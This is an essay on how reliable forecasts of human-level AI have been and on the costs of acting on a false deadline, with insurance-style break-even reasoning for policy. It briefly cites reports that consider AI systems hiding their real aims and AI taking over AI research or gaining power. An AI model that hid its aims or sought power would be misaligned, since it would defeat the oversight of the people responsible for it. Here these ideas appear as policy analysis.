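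The risk also depends on who hasn't yet heard the argument. In 2014 few investors or politicians had thought about superintelligence, so a persuasive book could recruit builders as easily as critics. By late 2026 the builders have all heard the argument, so a new warning is more likely to inform legislators or the public. An author can reduce the remaining risk by choosing carefully what to emphasise. An essay on how rivals could verify a treaty gives a general much less reason to hurry than one on the decisive advantage of arriving first.

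The book on digital beings contains little that would help anyone build AI faster, but one page is dangerous. To explain why the law should come first, the author has to point out that a company could design beings who never object to being property, and some company may not have thought of that. She should probably include the point anyway, because people who could profit from the idea will think of it sooner than the legislators who would have to forbid it. She might add a scene in which an AI system refuses an order to design such a being and explains why.

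## What does it cost to act on a deadline that turns out to be false?

Suppose the author publishes her essays and tells legislators that they have three years to protect digital beings, and three years later nothing much has happened. People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was wrong. Before she gives her own date, she should know how earlier forecasters fared and what harm a false alarm would do.

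### Dates that have passed

I. J. Good kept moving his deadline. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found several of Good's. In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962, he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1965, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970, he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years, a central date 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

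Vinge wrote in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but it had not arrived by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, which is still ahead. He knew that such forecasts had a bad reputation, since the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making them for thirty years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, which ends in about 2033.

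Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts made 62 of these predictions and non-experts made 33. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years or more.

Thirty-four per cent of the experts and 39 per cent of the non-experts predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Predicting AI in about twenty years is convenient for forecasters, because it makes the subject seem urgent but nobody will check the answer during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since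 only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

### What the failures show

This record looks worse than it is, because until someone builds human-level AI, the only forecasts of its date that can be checked are the ones that have failed. Every forecast that Armstrong and Sotala could check would have failed even if AI had been due the following year.

The surviving forecasts are also an odd sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts in a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also found that people exaggerate some of the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying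 it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, a forecast that has not yet been shown to be wrong.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts in general teach us little because most are too vague to mark right or wrong and few state how confident the forecaster was.

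Shorter-range forecasts about AI have been both too early and too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predicted dates for particular skills with what happened. Forecasters expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it didn't. They expected it to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. But according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

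Old failed forecasts are a good reason not to trust a single predicted year, but they are poor evidence that AI will come late. Armstrong and Sotala blame the poor results largely on lack of feedback. Experts improve when they soon find out whether they were right, but these forecasters were predicting a machine nobody had ever seen. Today's forecasters can check their predictions about test scores and revenue, as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2027*, but they still get no feedback on their predictions about the intelligence explosion itself.

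Today's forecasters also face a problem that their predecessors failed to solve. Many early forecasters calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that AI would follow. Forecasters now extrapolate from better measurements, but they still have to guess how good a system must be before it can replace a researcher. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous predictions and concluded that models do better than expert judgement. This favours forecasters who use models, but those models still depend on someone's guesses.

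The database does not give sceptics much support either. The current forecast that best fits the suspicious pattern is the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, 24 years away.

### Lost credibility

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that most people treat a named year as the moment they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, so he worries about 2027 passing without incident. If AI comes much later, say in 2035, people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence just when governments need their advice. He therefore wants them to avoid saying things now that would discredit them if AI arrives late.

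Giving a range of dates only partly protects a forecaster. *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, lists his forecast as incorrect because the thirty years he gave ended in 2023, and doesn't mention that his range ran to 2030.

The early history of AI suggests that a false deadline can discourage people from thinking about the subject for twenty years. After the first wave of optimism failed, a critical report led the British government to stop funding AI research at all but two universities. The money came back in the 1980s, but the embarrassment lasted longer. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier promises. A search for old forecasts found only three published between 1971 and 1992.

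A forecaster who names a dramatic date gains readers, but if the date proves wrong, the public may also stop listening to researchers who never gave one. Because other researchers share the damage, forecasters have a reason to be bolder than is good for their colleagues.

In 2025, one campaigner for a pause in AI development argued online that people concerned about AI should talk about timelines much less. The campaigner said that dates create panic, frighten newcomers without helping them work out what to do, and lead listeners to quibble about the forecast instead of facing the main argument. The campaigner also thought a pause would be a good idea on many timelines. Someone replied that careful forecasts had persuaded people in government to take AI seriously, and that a specific date can rouse people who vaguely assume that disaster is inevitable. Both are probably right about some audiences,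 because a minister needs some idea of the date to decide how soon to act, but voters can decide whether to support safety tests without one.

A warning that works can also look like a false alarm. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 only if nobody slows down. If their warning persuades companies to slow down and AI hasn't taken over the research by the end of 2027, many people will say the forecasters were wrong. They can reduce this problem by stating the condition whenever they state the date, though newspapers may leave the condition out.

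### Hurried work and abandoned projects

People who think they have two years don't wait for colleagues to find their mistakes. This matters most when the work becomes law. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse favour some rights for digital people but warn that others could make an AI takeover easier by giving AI legitimate power. A parliament that hurriedly granted AI broad rights might make the transition to advanced AI more dangerous, and if there were no intelligence explosion, it would have taken that risk for nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the general point that precautions taken on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive.

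Someone who drops a slow project loses the time spent finding a new one, as well as the value of the old one. The same campaigner described people who give up work that might peak in 2029, spend several months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse.

The loss grows if the deadline keeps moving. Someone who always believes it is four years away will never start a book that takes five, though in twenty years she could have written four such books.

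### Careers and savings

A false deadline can be expensive for the people who believe it. Suppose a 30-year-old expects AI to make money worthless by 2032 and stops putting $5,000 a year into her pension. After five years she changes her mind. If the fund grows by 5 per cent a year, she will have about $119,000 less when she retires at 65, though she may be glad that she spent the $25,000 while she was young.

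Leaving a degree or a profession early is often harder to undo. The best evidence in favor of doing so comes from people who bet their careers on AI and succeeded. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits he once thought such a career move was a pretty bad bet. He mentions Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside AI models and later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who is responsible for Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research.

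These are successes picked out afterwards, so they don't tell us how often such bets succeed or whether it is wise to bet on a date. All three bet that AI would be enormously important, and they have been right without an intelligence explosion. A student can make the same bet today, without giving up her degree or her pension, by learning skills that will be useful whether the explosion comes in 2028, in 2050 or never.

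### Racing and emergency powers

The worst harm arises when governments believe in the deadline. Ord gives the example of the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. They may keep China behind if transformative AI arrives soon. But by 2035 they may well have backfired, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this danger when drafting the rules, but was focused on shorter timelines.

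Even careful advice on preparing for an intelligence explosion can encourage a race. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and its allies might build a strong lead, which would let them slow down during the most dangerous period. They also suggest speeding up some AI research now, so that fewer easy improvements remain when the explosion begins, which would make it more gradual. If there was never going to be an explosion, the first policy worsens relations with China for no good reason, and the second might cause an explosion.

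Some people have kept their short timelines quiet for fear of starting a race. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone recalls a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that other people would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, without concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory and nobody else can check it, but the fear was reasonable. Secrecy also kept outsiders from preparing or pointing out errors in the forecast.

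Acting on a false deadline could also leave emergency powers in place indefinitely. A president who believes that a rival is a year away from superintelligence could demand control over companies, researchers and data centres that no legislature would grant in normal times. If the year passes without superintelligence, the president can say that the danger is still coming. A war or an epidemic eventually ends, but if the predicted event never happens, there is no obvious time to hand the powers back. Legislators who grant such powers should therefore make them expire on a fixed date, and require a new vote and new evidence to renew them.

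### The insurance argument

Waiting for proof could be worse than any of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early have little evidence to guide them, while those that wait may have no time left to act. According to the report, governments that wait could act too late, at least if AI progresses extremely fast and systems often hide their real aims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats the warning for state legislators.

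MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people face this problem whenever they insure a house, because they have to buy the policy before they know whether there will be a fire. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but their argument doesn't depend on odds that high, because much of the preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unnecessary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a precedent in early studies of global warming and the ozone hole, which predicted damage before anyone had detected it.

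The argument gives a simple rule. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is higher than

break-even probability = cost of preparing ÷ loss averted if an explosion comes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can spend $100 million on training officials and drafting rules. An unprepared transition would cost the country $10 trillion, and the preparation has a 1 per cent chance of preventing that loss. If an explosion comes, the preparation therefore saves $100 billion on average, so the spending breaks even if the probability of an explosion is one in a thousand. Ord doubts that there will be an explosion, but he finds it credible, and few people who find something credible would put its probability below one in a thousand. The government might reasonably pay even at a slightly lower probability, as a homeowner does for insurance, because a catastrophe would hurt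 far more than the premium.

### When the insurance is a bad buy

Small changes to the story produce very different answers.

| Preparation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1% |
| Costs $100 million every year for 30 years | 3% |
| Costs $50 billion | 50% |
| Also does $25 billion of harm if no explosion comes | 20% |
| Has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing the loss | 100% |

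The second row matters to anyone who keeps renewing a false deadline, because they pay the premium each time. A long halt to medical AI could easily belong in the third row, since it would harm patients even if there were no explosion. In the fourth row, the chance of an explosion is 20 per cent. Preparing averts $20 billion of harm on average, but it also has an 80 per cent chance of doing $25 billion of harm, which cancels out the benefit.

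The last row shows how much depends on whether the preparation works, and there is usually very little evidence about that. People arguing over timelines may disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of an explosion this decade, but they could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance that a training course for officials would prevent a disaster.

No probability that the deadline is real can justify a policy that makes the intelligence explosion more dangerous. A reckless race, for example, is a bad response even if the deadline is false, and it is worse if the deadline is real, because the explosion it made more dangerous would then happen.

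The rule breaks down when people put an almost unlimited value on the loss. If a bad transition would ruin the next million years, the break-even probability is close to zero for nearly any policy that might help. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would pass the test, but so would a crash programme to build it before a dictator does, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. (Alexander's imaginary AI, which obeys anyone who threatens it with a large enough punishment, makes the same mistake.) People who use the insurance argument should therefore have to explain why their policy would reduce the danger, what would be lost if they were wrong, and how others could undo it.

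### Work that is useful either way

The easiest way to avoid losses from a false deadline is to choose work whose ordinary benefits justify the effort, so that the break-even probability is zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse want civil servants to be able to use the best AI models, which would improve government even if AI stopped advancing tomorrow. Defences against engineered diseases are useful as long as people can engineer diseases. Laws that prevent a small group from seizing power using AI surveillance are worth having at today's level of AI.

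Rules that produce evidence would also be useful even if the deadline turned out to be false. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends process regulations, which help people find, study and debate risks before anyone decides what to forbid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests encouraging insurance, so that companies have a financial reason to make their systems safe. Both would help governments cope with ordinary accidents and let them find out sooner whether the larger danger is real.

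Some work has little or no value unless an intelligence explosion happens. An agreement between America and China to share power after one of them builds superintelligence is worthless if nobody builds it. Rules for sending probes to other stars could go unused for centuries, and so could plans for governing a country while a century of technology arrives in ten years.

Governments can limit what they lose to a false deadline by writing rules that take effect only under certain conditions. If those conditions are never met, only the drafting is wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. They also propose agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine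 learning researchers. But outsiders must be able to measure the conditions, and METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows how hard that could be.

Some problems can wait. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, but it puts off work on some risks until people know more about the abilities that would cause them, because remedies are much easier to design then. This delay relies on AI improving without large sudden jumps, so people who expect fewer warning signs should put off less.

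Most of the book on digital beings will be relevant if somebody eventually makes such beings, with or without an intelligence explosion. The chapter on copying will be needed whenever a mind can be copied, whether that takes three years or sixty. A chapter on how ministers could decide everything in a fortnight would be useful only in an explosion, so the author should keep it short, and its title doesn't need a year.
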